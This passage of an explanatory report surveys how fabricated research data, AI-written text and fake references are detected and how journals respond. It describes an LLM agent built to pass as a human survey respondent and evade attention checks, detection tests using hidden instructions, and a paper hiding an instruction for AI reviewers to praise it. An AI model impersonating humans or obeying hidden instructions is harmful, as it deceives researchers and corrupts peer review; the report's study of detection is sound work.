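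Those detectors were designed mainly for ordinary pictures. *Forensic analysis of synthetically generated western blot images* reports good accuracy from specialised detectors, tested on more than 14,000 real blots and 24,000 synthetic ones made by four generators. The result is encouraging because the detectors had not been trained on synthetic blots, but it may not extend to newer generators.

Publishers also use software that looks for reused images. Mo and colleagues list ImageTwin and Proofig, which can recognise a picture even if it has been flipped or rotated. Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha (2024), in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, extended this approach to large collections. Their program extracts the figures from each paper, separates them into panels and links papers with matching panels. It grouped suspected mill papers even when they made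 up only 121 of the 4,869 papers in the collection. But it can't link papers this way if a mill generates a new blot for each one.

### AI agents that answer surveys

A researcher can also publish invented data without knowing it. Many researchers who study attitudes, health and behaviour pay people to answer questionnaires online, and a participant could have an AI agent answer instead.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an AI agent that answers online surveys. The agent was given an age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed with occasional mistakes. It made only 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people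 and simple bots. Westwood also set it tasks that are easy for an LLM but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent had been instructed to imitate human limits, and it declined 97.7% of these tasks.

A few such agents could change the result of a close poll. If one candidate leads by a percentage point in a sample of 1,600, the lead is 16 people, and 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. But the agents would first have to get into the sample, which Westwood thinks is easiest in surveys that anyone can join and probably impossible in those that select people by address or random telephone number.

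Westwood showed that such agents could work, but not how many were already answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to count them. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that caught agents but rarely flagged people. The best one measured typing, including unusually fast or evenly timed keystrokes. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that an agent would read and a person would not see.

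At least one of the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person. On the seven platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific's share did not differ significantly from the in-person share. Some people at home may have failed because they pasted in text or looked up answers.

The flagged responses changed a result. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. When the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

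An earlier study that Prolific funded also singled out MTurk. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses there, but under 1% of around 4,800 from 12 other companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

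The later evidence supports part of each position. Zhang's tests caught every autonomous agent whose designer did not know what the tests were, including agents with an improved version of Westwood's instructions. An expert who knew the tests built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That cost would deter someone trying to make money from surveys, but probably not a government or company trying to influence a poll.

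Zhang's tests may also miss people who take a survey themselves and ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

None of these studies traced AI-written answers into an official statistic. Government surveys that choose which households to contact are less exposed than online panels, and NHANES also examines its participants in person. The risk is greater for officials who commission a quick online poll or cite academic studies that used one.

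### Medical models built on data of unknown origin

Invented data may already have affected patients through public datasets of unknown origin. Kaggle, a website owned by Google, lets anyone upload a dataset, and researchers use these datasets to build models that predict disease. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) investigated two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither came with information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. QUT (2026) reports that both scored zero out of nine on the provenance items in a standard checklist for prediction models.

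The files themselves also looked wrong, with thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either dataset was authentic and concluded that neither should inform research or care, though the flaws do not prove that somebody invented the patients.

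They found 125 studies of prediction models based on the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, one was cited in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the studies. One team said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, no policy document cited any of the studies, so the datasets reached medical products without first informing a guideline.

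Some authors supplied a source for the stroke data themselves. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts conflict, so most of them must be wrong, even if the patients are real.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe their data, that synthetic data are legitimate on the site, and that the datasets are meant for testing software, not for medical decisions. This is a reasonable defence of hosting synthetic data, but it would be stronger if the pages clearly labelled the data as synthetic.

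Adrian Barnett, who worked on the study with Gibson, also complained to Kaggle about a separate collection of supposed stroke photographs. It included pictures of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, and of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. The complaint failed, but Barnett then matched four of the images to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and Kaggle removed the collection (Retraction Watch, *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026).

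The stroke dataset from Gibson's study was still online in July 2026. In a new preprint that month, researchers defended using it on the grounds that more than 100 papers already had, a figure they took from the research that exposed the dataset. QUT had counted seven retractions by then. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether these cases are typical.

### Checking averages with GRIM

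Some checks need only the numbers printed in a paper. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) shows whether a reported average is arithmetically possible.

Suppose 28 people each rate their pain as a whole number from 1 to 10, and the paper reports an average of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Rounded to two decimals, a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no total gives 5.19. The average, the number of people or the description of the scale must be wrong.

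With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can occur. Somebody who made up an average without calculating it would pick an impossible one about 72% of the time. The test becomes weaker as the group grows, and with 100 people or more, every average to two decimal places is possible. It also works only for whole-number data, so it cannot check an average blood concentration. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. *Statistical heartburn* applied both tests to four papers about pizza from a Cornell laboratory. Most of the groups in those papers were small enough for the tests to work.

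Reviewers of evidence can use GRIM too. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a systematic review of animal experiments, found possible inconsistencies in 7 of the 11 studies it could test. Excluding those seven changed the pooled result little. An inconsistency may result from a typing error or from some participants skipping a question.

GRIM catches people who invent averages, but not those who invent the records and then calculate the averages correctly. If a program generates 28 pain ratings that add up to 145, it will report an average of 5.18, which is possible. Statcheck, which recalculates p-values from the test results printed beside them, has the same limitation. Forgers could always have passed these checks by filling in a spreadsheet with invented records, but an LLM makes the full set of records as easy to produce as a single average.

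### Baseline tables and patient records

Most reports of randomised trials include a table comparing the groups before treatment. Since chance decides who goes into each group, about half of the p-values for differences in measurements such as age or weight should be above 0.5. People who invent such tables often make the groups too similar, which makes too many of the p-values high. In a real trial with 20 unrelated measurements, the probability that all 20 p-values are above 0.5 is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

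Real measurements are often related, as height and weight are, so the true probability would be higher. Rounding and mislabelled figures can also produce odd results in an honest trial. Mo and colleagues discuss an analysis that applied a baseline test to 5,087 trials, which shows that the test can work on a large scale. But like GRIM, it can miss invented data. If software generates 200 patients and assigns them to groups at random, the baseline table will show the right amount of variation.

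Investigators can check more when they have individual patient records. Mo and colleagues also discuss the anaesthetist John Carlisle's audit of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle judged that 44% of the 153 trials with patient records contained false data, compared with 2% of those without. The journal did not request records at random, so part of the gap may reflect which trials it asked about. Still, many of the problems would not have shown up in a summary table.

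An investigator with the records can look for repeated rows, impossible dates and suspiciously complete data, since real records usually have gaps. In Momosaki's hospital data, 27% of otherwise eligible records had no body mass index, while the three synthetic datasets had no missing values.

Digits can also reveal invented data. The last digits of precise measurements should usually be spread evenly from 0 to 9, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others. First digits follow a different pattern, Benford's law, in data that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations. The expected share of numbers beginning with digit *a* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*a*), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of forensic methods, cautions that the law needs at least 250 observations and does not apply to normally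 distributed data, which rules out many medical measurements. A forger may also evade digit checks by telling software to produce realistic digits.

Relationships between variables are harder to invent because there are so many of them: nine measurements form 36 pairs. Momosaki's results show how badly an LLM can get these relationships wrong when it has only averages to work from. An investigator can compare the correlations in a suspect dataset with those in genuine studies of the same disease. This requires good comparison data, which a forger can also use to copy the relationships. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* warns that open repositories give paper mills this kind of material.

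### Proof that the study took place

*Scientific slop* argues that investigators will inevitably lose to generators that learn to produce realistic noise. That may be too pessimistic about careless forgeries, but Taloni's four undetected datasets support it for careful ones. When the numbers look right, investigators still need to establish whether the study took place.

Luo and colleagues want journals to require original, uncropped images and to check the information that a camera or instrument stores with them. They also want reviewers to look for biological errors, such as a protein band at the wrong weight. Hartung and colleagues recommend technical standards that record a file's history from the instrument to the published figure. Ordinary editing software can remove this history, so its absence does not prove fraud.

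A clinical trial should also leave evidence outside the authors' files. Researchers normally enter it in a public registry before recruiting patients, an ethics committee approves it, and a hospital has records of the people treated. The fake eye-surgery trial had no registry entry, so it would have failed this check. But a registration number helps only if somebody looks it up. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a paper on a heart device that a journal was investigating because the paper gave a different trial's registration number.

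Gibson and colleagues recommend that journals and data repositories require authors to state where their data came from. This would have stopped the Kaggle papers that named no source, but not those that named a false one. To catch those, somebody would have to ask the named clinic whether it had supplied the data.

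## Screening papers and references for fabrication

An editor who receives hundreds of manuscripts cannot phone a clinic about every one, so journals use software to choose which to investigate. The software checks material that is easy to examine, such as wording, reference lists and submission records.

A screening tool's sensitivity is the share of fabricated items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine items that it clears. An editor also needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which depends on how common fakes are, as with the western blot detectors.

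### Telltale phrases

The oldest of these methods looks for tortured phrases, the odd synonyms that rewording software leaves in copied text. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, runs a public website called the Problematic Paper Screener that searches about 130 million articles for them. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) described a list of 276 phrases, such as "fake neural organization" for "artificial neural network", that had flagged 1,694 papers. By early 2025 the list had 6,545 phrases and had flagged 18,582 documents, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Cabanac, in *Problematic Paper Screener*, says the site has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions.

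A single odd phrase may be innocent, so the site's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page lists an article only if it contains at least five, or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Only 3% of the articles with any listed phrase meet that standard. People then assess the listed articles, partly because a paper about tortured phrases will also contain them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), one such paper, predicts that the Screener will pick it up.

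The search can also go wrong. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a new search program on articles from Hindawi. They checked 200 results by hand and found 48 false positives, which they traced to faults in the database's indexing and the Screener's queries. Finding new phrases automatically is harder still. The best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured.

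LLMs use the correct terms, so this method now works best on older papers, which reviewers still find and cite. The Screener covers only published work, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley among the publishers that use it or its phrase list in their own checks.

The Screener also looks for leftover chatbot phrases. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed 500 examples from the Academ-AI collection, most of them identified by such phrases. The examples seemed to appear more in journals with higher citation scores and higher publication fees, which should be able to afford careful editing.

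### Detectors of machine-written text

Most authors delete the telltale phrases, so commercial detectors analyze the style of the whole text. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to one of its tracks, 18.4% of the total, without review after checking them with one such detector, Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) give this example in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* and show how quickly such detectors can go out of date.

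In one study, 23 LLM versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrote 4,000 abstracts that dated from before ChatGPT. The researchers then trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on the same version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually did well too, but they caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version.

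A journal could run a separate detector for each version, but the false flags would add up. If 23 detectors each flagged 1% of human-written abstracts independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. In the experiment, their mistakes partly overlapped, so they flagged 11.9%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

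A paper correctly flagged as containing AI-generated text may still contain no fabrication. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. They then ran both versions of each abstract through Pangram and another detector, GPTZero.

| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
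| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, polished by an LLM | 64% | 38% |
| Originals, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| The same, polished by an LLM | 80% | 49% |

The flags on the polished versions are correct, because an LLM rewrote the text, but the research had not changed. Many journals allow this kind of help if authors declare it. When Karr and colleagues put the LLM-written abstracts through software sold to disguise machine writing, each detector flagged about 4% or fewer. An author who openly uses an LLM to polish a paper is therefore more likely to be flagged than a cheat who disguises machine-written text.

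Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long, formal words and warn that detectors may treat some disciplines unfairly. But Pangram flagged no abstracts from a decade earlier, including those in theology, so greater use of LLMs by theologians seems at least as good an explanation for the gap.

### A classifier trained on retracted papers

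A classifier trained on known fakes comes closer to detecting fabrication itself. Baptiste Scancar, Adrian Barnett and two colleagues described one in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (*The BMJ*, January 2026). They trained BERT, a small language model, to distinguish 2,202 retracted papers that Retraction Watch's database labels as paper-mill products from 2,202 control papers that they presumed to be genuine.

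The classifier uses only titles and abstracts because many full papers are behind paywalls. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so the team split each title and abstract into sentences and gave every sentence its paper's label. For a new paper, BERT estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper. The paper's score is the average of these probabilities.

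The team held back 551 papers for testing, and the classifier labelled 502 of them correctly, an accuracy of 91%. It flagged 239 of the 276 mill papers (a sensitivity of 87%) and cleared 263 of the 275 controls (a specificity of 96%). In a second test, on suspected mill papers that image experts had identified, it flagged 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) and cleared 3,073 of 3,100 controls (99%).

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The classifier flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

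The share of papers that really came from mills may be higher or lower than the flagged share, because the classifier misses some mill papers and flags some genuine ones. If *p* is the true share, then

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The first test's figures give (0.0987 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.866 + 0.956 − 1), or about 6.7%. The second test's figures give 10.4%. The table shows how much the result depends on specificity if sensitivity stays at 87%.

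| Specificity | True share of mill papers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (second test) | 10.4% | 92% |
| 95.6% (first test) | 6.7% | 59% |
| 93% (hypothetical) | 3.6% | 32% |
| 90.1% (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of flags are correct, assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. That assumption does not quite fit their result. At the first test's error rates, they would have flagged 12.6% of papers if 10% came from mills, but they flagged 9.87%.

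The first test's specificity was estimated from only 275 controls. Allowing for chance alone, it could be anywhere between about 92.5% and 97.5%, which would put the true share between roughly 3% and 9%.

The choice of controls creates a larger uncertainty. The researchers could not use randomly chosen cancer papers as controls, because some would have been undetected mill papers. A third of their training controls came from four elite journals, including *Cell*, and another third from Sweden, Finland and Norway. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and 5% were papers by Chinese authors in the four elite journals. The second test's controls came from the Nordic countries and the elite journals, which may help explain its higher specificity. A modest but honest gene study from a provincial Chinese hospital is unlike any of these controls and may well resemble a mill paper,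 because mills imitate such studies.

The results suggest that false flags are most likely among papers from China. The classifier flagged only 2% of US papers, so it cannot be wrongly flagging more than about 2% of genuine US papers. But it flagged 36% of papers from China, and these made up about two thirds of all flags. The overall estimate therefore depends mainly on how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary Chinese papers, which the tests hardly measured.

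Scancar and colleagues suggest that the classifier is not biased against Chinese papers, because these made up 90% of the mill papers it wrongly cleared, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But half of the test papers were controls, and few of those were Chinese, so Chinese papers must have made up about 90% of the mill papers. They would therefore be expected to make up about 90% of the misses if the classifier had no bias either way.

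The rise in the flagged share over time is better evidence than its level. If the classifier's specificity had always been 93%, it would have flagged at least 6% or 7% of papers in the early 2000s, not 1%. But research topics have changed since then, so its specificity may have fallen. The flagged share stopped growing after 2022, perhaps because publishers became better at stopping mill papers or because mills adopted new templates with the help of AI. PubMed is also slow to list the newest papers.

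The classifier does not cover clinical trials or literature reviews, the two kinds of paper that medical guideline panels rely on most. Scancar and colleagues left them out because they expected paper mills to use different templates for them.

### Links to retracted papers

Reference lists offer another clue, since mill papers often cite one another. A second detector on Cabanac's site, Feet of Clay, flags papers that cite retracted work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tested whether papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be retracted later. The study recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 cited a paper retracted by the end of January 2024, then counted the retractions that followed, up to October 2026.

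Journals later retracted 0.035% of the papers with no retracted references and 0.27% of those with one. Some of this difference arises because retractions cluster in particular journals. Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of a later retraction were still about three times as high for papers that cited retracted work.

Citing retracted work is a real warning sign, but it misses most cases and gives many false alarms. Of the papers that journals later retracted, 84% cited no retracted work. Of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, journals retracted only nine. Many of the 1,000 were literature reviews, which cite many papers and are seldom retracted. Excluding reviews from the ranking raised the number to 22. Some of the other 978 may still deserve retraction, because journals retract bad papers slowly and miss some entirely.

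A screening tool can also look excellent during a wave of mass retractions and poor a few months later. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before such a wave, a journal's past retraction rate predicted retractions much better. Journals later retracted 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked highest by that rate, compared with 0.1% from the later starting date.

### Checking whether references exist

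Checking a reference looks simpler, because the cited work either exists or does not. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 good and 33 bad. The bad references included invented works and real works with wrong details.

The last two columns of the table show how each checker would perform on ordinary papers if its error rates held for 10,000 references, 27 of them fake. That is the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central.

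| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Flags per 10,000 references | Correct flags among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | about 5,100 | 26 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | about 4,800 | 25 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | about 4,000 | 24 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | about 7,500 | 20 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | about 2,800 | 15 |

RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 bad references, but also 36 of the 71 good ones (51%). At those rates, if it screened 10,000 references of which 27 were fake, it would flag about 26 of the fakes and about 5,060 of the others. Only about one flag in 195 would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one good reference in 380.

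The test covered only three documents, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 bad references. The false flags came partly from errors in extracting references from PDF files and from gaps in the databases, both of which vary from paper to paper. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but most of RefChecker's flags would still be wrong unless the rates were off by a factor of more than 100.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a larger test, found a similar problem. It assembled 2,526 real and false references and used some of them to compare 13 tools. The tools wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real references. The tool with the lowest rate looked up only each paper's digital identifier and caught 22% of the false references.

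With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the real ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers.

Kim and colleagues did much better with two stages. Ordinary software checks each reference first, and an LLM checks only those the software cannot settle. The best version caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They built the software alongside the test, so they describe these results as an upper limit on performance. Even so, with 27 fakes per 10,000 references, only about one flagged reference in 15 would be fake. The method may still be useful, since a paper with 50 references would have about two false flags, which somebody could look up in a few minutes.

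Some developers test their checkers only on known fake references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) used 100 confirmed fake references from NeurIPS papers. Such a test measures sensitivity but not how many real references the checker would flag, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works cited with wrong details as hallucinated, a different tool ranked first. Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references in their audit of computing education were ordinary errors or acceptable variants.

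False positives can invalidate a whole audit. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. In November İlter replaced that paper with a correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had lost spaces between words and damaged identifiers when reading references from PDF files, and it had extracted no references from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). None of the citations that the original audit had counted as missing was fabricated.

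Some of the 13 would pass many automatic checks. Nine blended real and invented details, and two of those had the correct identifier of the real paper they distorted, so both would have passed a check that only looks up identifiers. An automatic comparison of authors' names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

### Screening shared between publishers

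Much of the evidence against a paper mill is invisible to any one journal. The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026) points out that mill papers are scattered across journals and that people usually examine them one at a time. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, runs a shared system called the Integrity Hub partly for this reason.

The Hub can detect an author who sends the same manuscript to several publishers at once. *A community driven boost for research integrity*, an Elsevier article, reports that by May 2024, 12 publishers were using this check to screen 35,000 manuscripts a month and finding that about 1% were duplicates. A confirmed duplicate breaks the journals' rules whether or not the research is real. This gives the check an advantage over screening for a suspicious writing style, which breaks no rule.

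The Hub has since grown. STM (2026) reports that more than 50 publishers use it to screen 200,000 papers a month with 20 tools. This screening intercepts about 1,000 submissions a month, or 0.5%, on suspicion of paper-mill activity. Scancar and colleagues cite reports that mills account for between 2% and 46% of submissions, depending on the journal. The Hub may therefore be missing many mill papers, or its members may attract fewer of them than the journals in those reports.

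Publishers' own figures are hard to compare. *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature* claims that the company identified more than 83,000 paper-mill papers in two years. That is about 3,500 a month at one publisher, more than three times the Hub's total for all its members. The two organisations are probably counting different things. Neither figure comes with an error rate, so it is unclear how many of these papers were fake or how many honest authors had their work delayed.

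Using more tools also creates more false flags. If each of the Hub's 20 tools wrongly flagged 1% of honest manuscripts, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 18% of honest manuscripts would receive at least one flag. Publishers can reduce this by requiring several warning signs before they act. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews at 13 organisations, says staff still assess manuscripts with multiple flags. It calls false positives an area for further development.

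Coverage is also limited. Some large publishers have integrity teams of more than 100 people, while small ones may have nobody. The Hub charges fees based on the number of manuscripts a publisher receives, and its members are a small fraction of the world's thousands of publishers. A mill whose paper fails screening at a member publisher can send it to a journal outside the Hub.

### What a flag can justify

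A flag can justify a closer look. Three journals are piloting the cancer classifier this way, with people making every decision and no rejections based on its score alone. If 59% of its flags are right, as the first test implies, most requests for original data after a flag would concern paper-mill papers, and the requests would be only a small inconvenience to honest authors. Rejecting every flagged paper would turn away about 41 honest papers for every 59 from paper mills.

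Screening can also help researchers estimate how common fabrication is across a whole literature, if they know the tool's error rates on the kind of paper they are screening. Such an estimate can be sound even if nobody can tell which papers are fake, but then it is not evidence against any individual paper. For example, a reader who learns that 36% of Chinese cancer papers were flagged has learned almost nothing about a particular Chinese paper.

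An accusation needs evidence from the case itself, such as a trial registration that belongs to another study or a cited work that a person has searched for and cannot find. Kim and colleagues warn that "A flag from any verifier is an accusation against a named author" and recommend using flags only to prompt human review.

Fabricators also learn from the screening tools how to avoid detection. Anyone can run a public reference checker on a fake paper and replace whatever it flags, perhaps with real works that do not support the text. A mill that learns which abstracts a classifier flags can rewrite its template. The three pilot journals therefore do not tell authors when the classifier flags a paper. This probably slows the mills, but it also prevents honest authors from challenging a flag that may have delayed or damaged their submission.

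## How journals and preprint servers respond

When an editor confirms that a reference or dataset is false, someone has to decide what happens to the paper and its authors. An editor can reject a manuscript with one email, but retracting a published paper usually takes an investigation, and other researchers can keep citing the paper in the meantime. Journals therefore try to settle as much as they can with rules that apply at submission.

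### What authors must declare

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, ruled out AI tools as authors in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. COPE (2023) gave the same reason as the ICMJE, and added that AI tools cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. Authors who use AI to write text, make images or analyse data must name the tool in the methods section and explain how they used it. They are "fully responsible" for the whole manuscript, including the parts the tool produced.

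In January, the ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Authors must describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and may not cite AI output as a primary source. The ICMJE also warns that failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

The large publishers have similar rules. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (August 2026) ranks uses of AI by risk. The highest-risk category, red, covers fabricating data, citations or results, using an LLM for a study's core reasoning without disclosing it, and leaving peer review to an LLM. Elsevier announced an updated policy the same month, and Zhang (2026) presents it in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* as a way to help researchers use AI with confidence. One journal that follows Elsevier's policy tells authors in its *Statement on the use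 of generative artificial intelligence* to check AI-generated references in particular, because they may not be real.

Journals never allowed invented data or references, so these clauses forbid nothing new, but they make it harder for an author to plead ignorance. Publishers have found it harder to decide how to treat light editing. In *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, apparently an older page, Springer Nature exempts AI copy editing from declaration, but in *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* the company tells authors to declare it. Bradford reports in *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* that Glynn, who analysed the Academ-AI examples, wants publishers to drop such exemptions because nobody can say where light editing ends.

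The ICMJE also tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that may not keep them confidential, unless the authors agree. Some authors evidently expect reviewers to upload them anyway. Retraction Watch describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for any AI system reading it to write a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny lettering the same colour as the graph. The publisher has retracted the paper.

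### What the policies changed

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether journals' AI policies affect how authors write. Their study, later published in *PNAS*, covered 5,114 highly cited journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529.

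The researchers He and Bu used a statistical method that estimates how much of a large group of abstracts came from AI but doesn't classify individual abstracts. The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. Three other detection methods gave similar results.

The study has a weakness that He and Bu acknowledge. They knew which policies existed in January 2025 but not when each one began, so they counted some papers as published under a policy that the journal had not yet adopted. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure than in January. If many of the policies were new, the study could have missed a real effect. Most of the policies were not meant to reduce AI use anyway, since 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing.

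Disclosure rates are a fairer test of the journals' AI policies, which look worse by this measure. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the researchers estimated that 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals in the study had one, so this is little evidence that the policies made authors more likely to disclose AI use.

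However, the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for the disclosure statement just before the reference list, and a few collect it in the cover letter or the submission system, so the true disclosure rate is probably higher. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use. Even these figures probably understate AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) suggests that authors worry about how editors and colleagues would react to disclosure.

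Better disclosure would not necessarily mean less fabrication. He and Bu could not distinguish an author who polished a paragraph from one who generated a whole paper, and someone willing to invent a trial will also make a false declaration. Some journals do not appear to read what they publish. A mathematics educator tired of spam invitations told Retraction Watch that an obstetrics journal had published the educator's deliberately nonsensical ChatGPT manuscript on pregnancy cravings for prime numbers.

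### Bans and submission limits

Preprint servers rely on authors' honesty even more than journals do. At arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computing, volunteer moderators check that submissions are scholarly and relevant, but there is no peer review. In late 2025, after receiving large numbers of AI-generated review articles, arXiv began requiring computer science reviews and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, The Decoder reported.

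In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and leftover LLM comments, such as a note to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". arXiv's rules make every author responsible for the whole paper, so even a co-author who never used the LLM may be banned.

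The threshold, which arXiv's scientific director confirmed to CERN Courier (2026), protects authors from weak evidence such as a detector score. Leftover comments clearly meet it, but invented references are less certain proof because, as Sakai and colleagues pointed out, an author can copy a reference to a nonexistent work from Google Scholar without using an LLM. This is careless too, but the ban is for failing to check AI output. İlter's false alarms also show that a person needs to look up each missing reference before accusing anybody.

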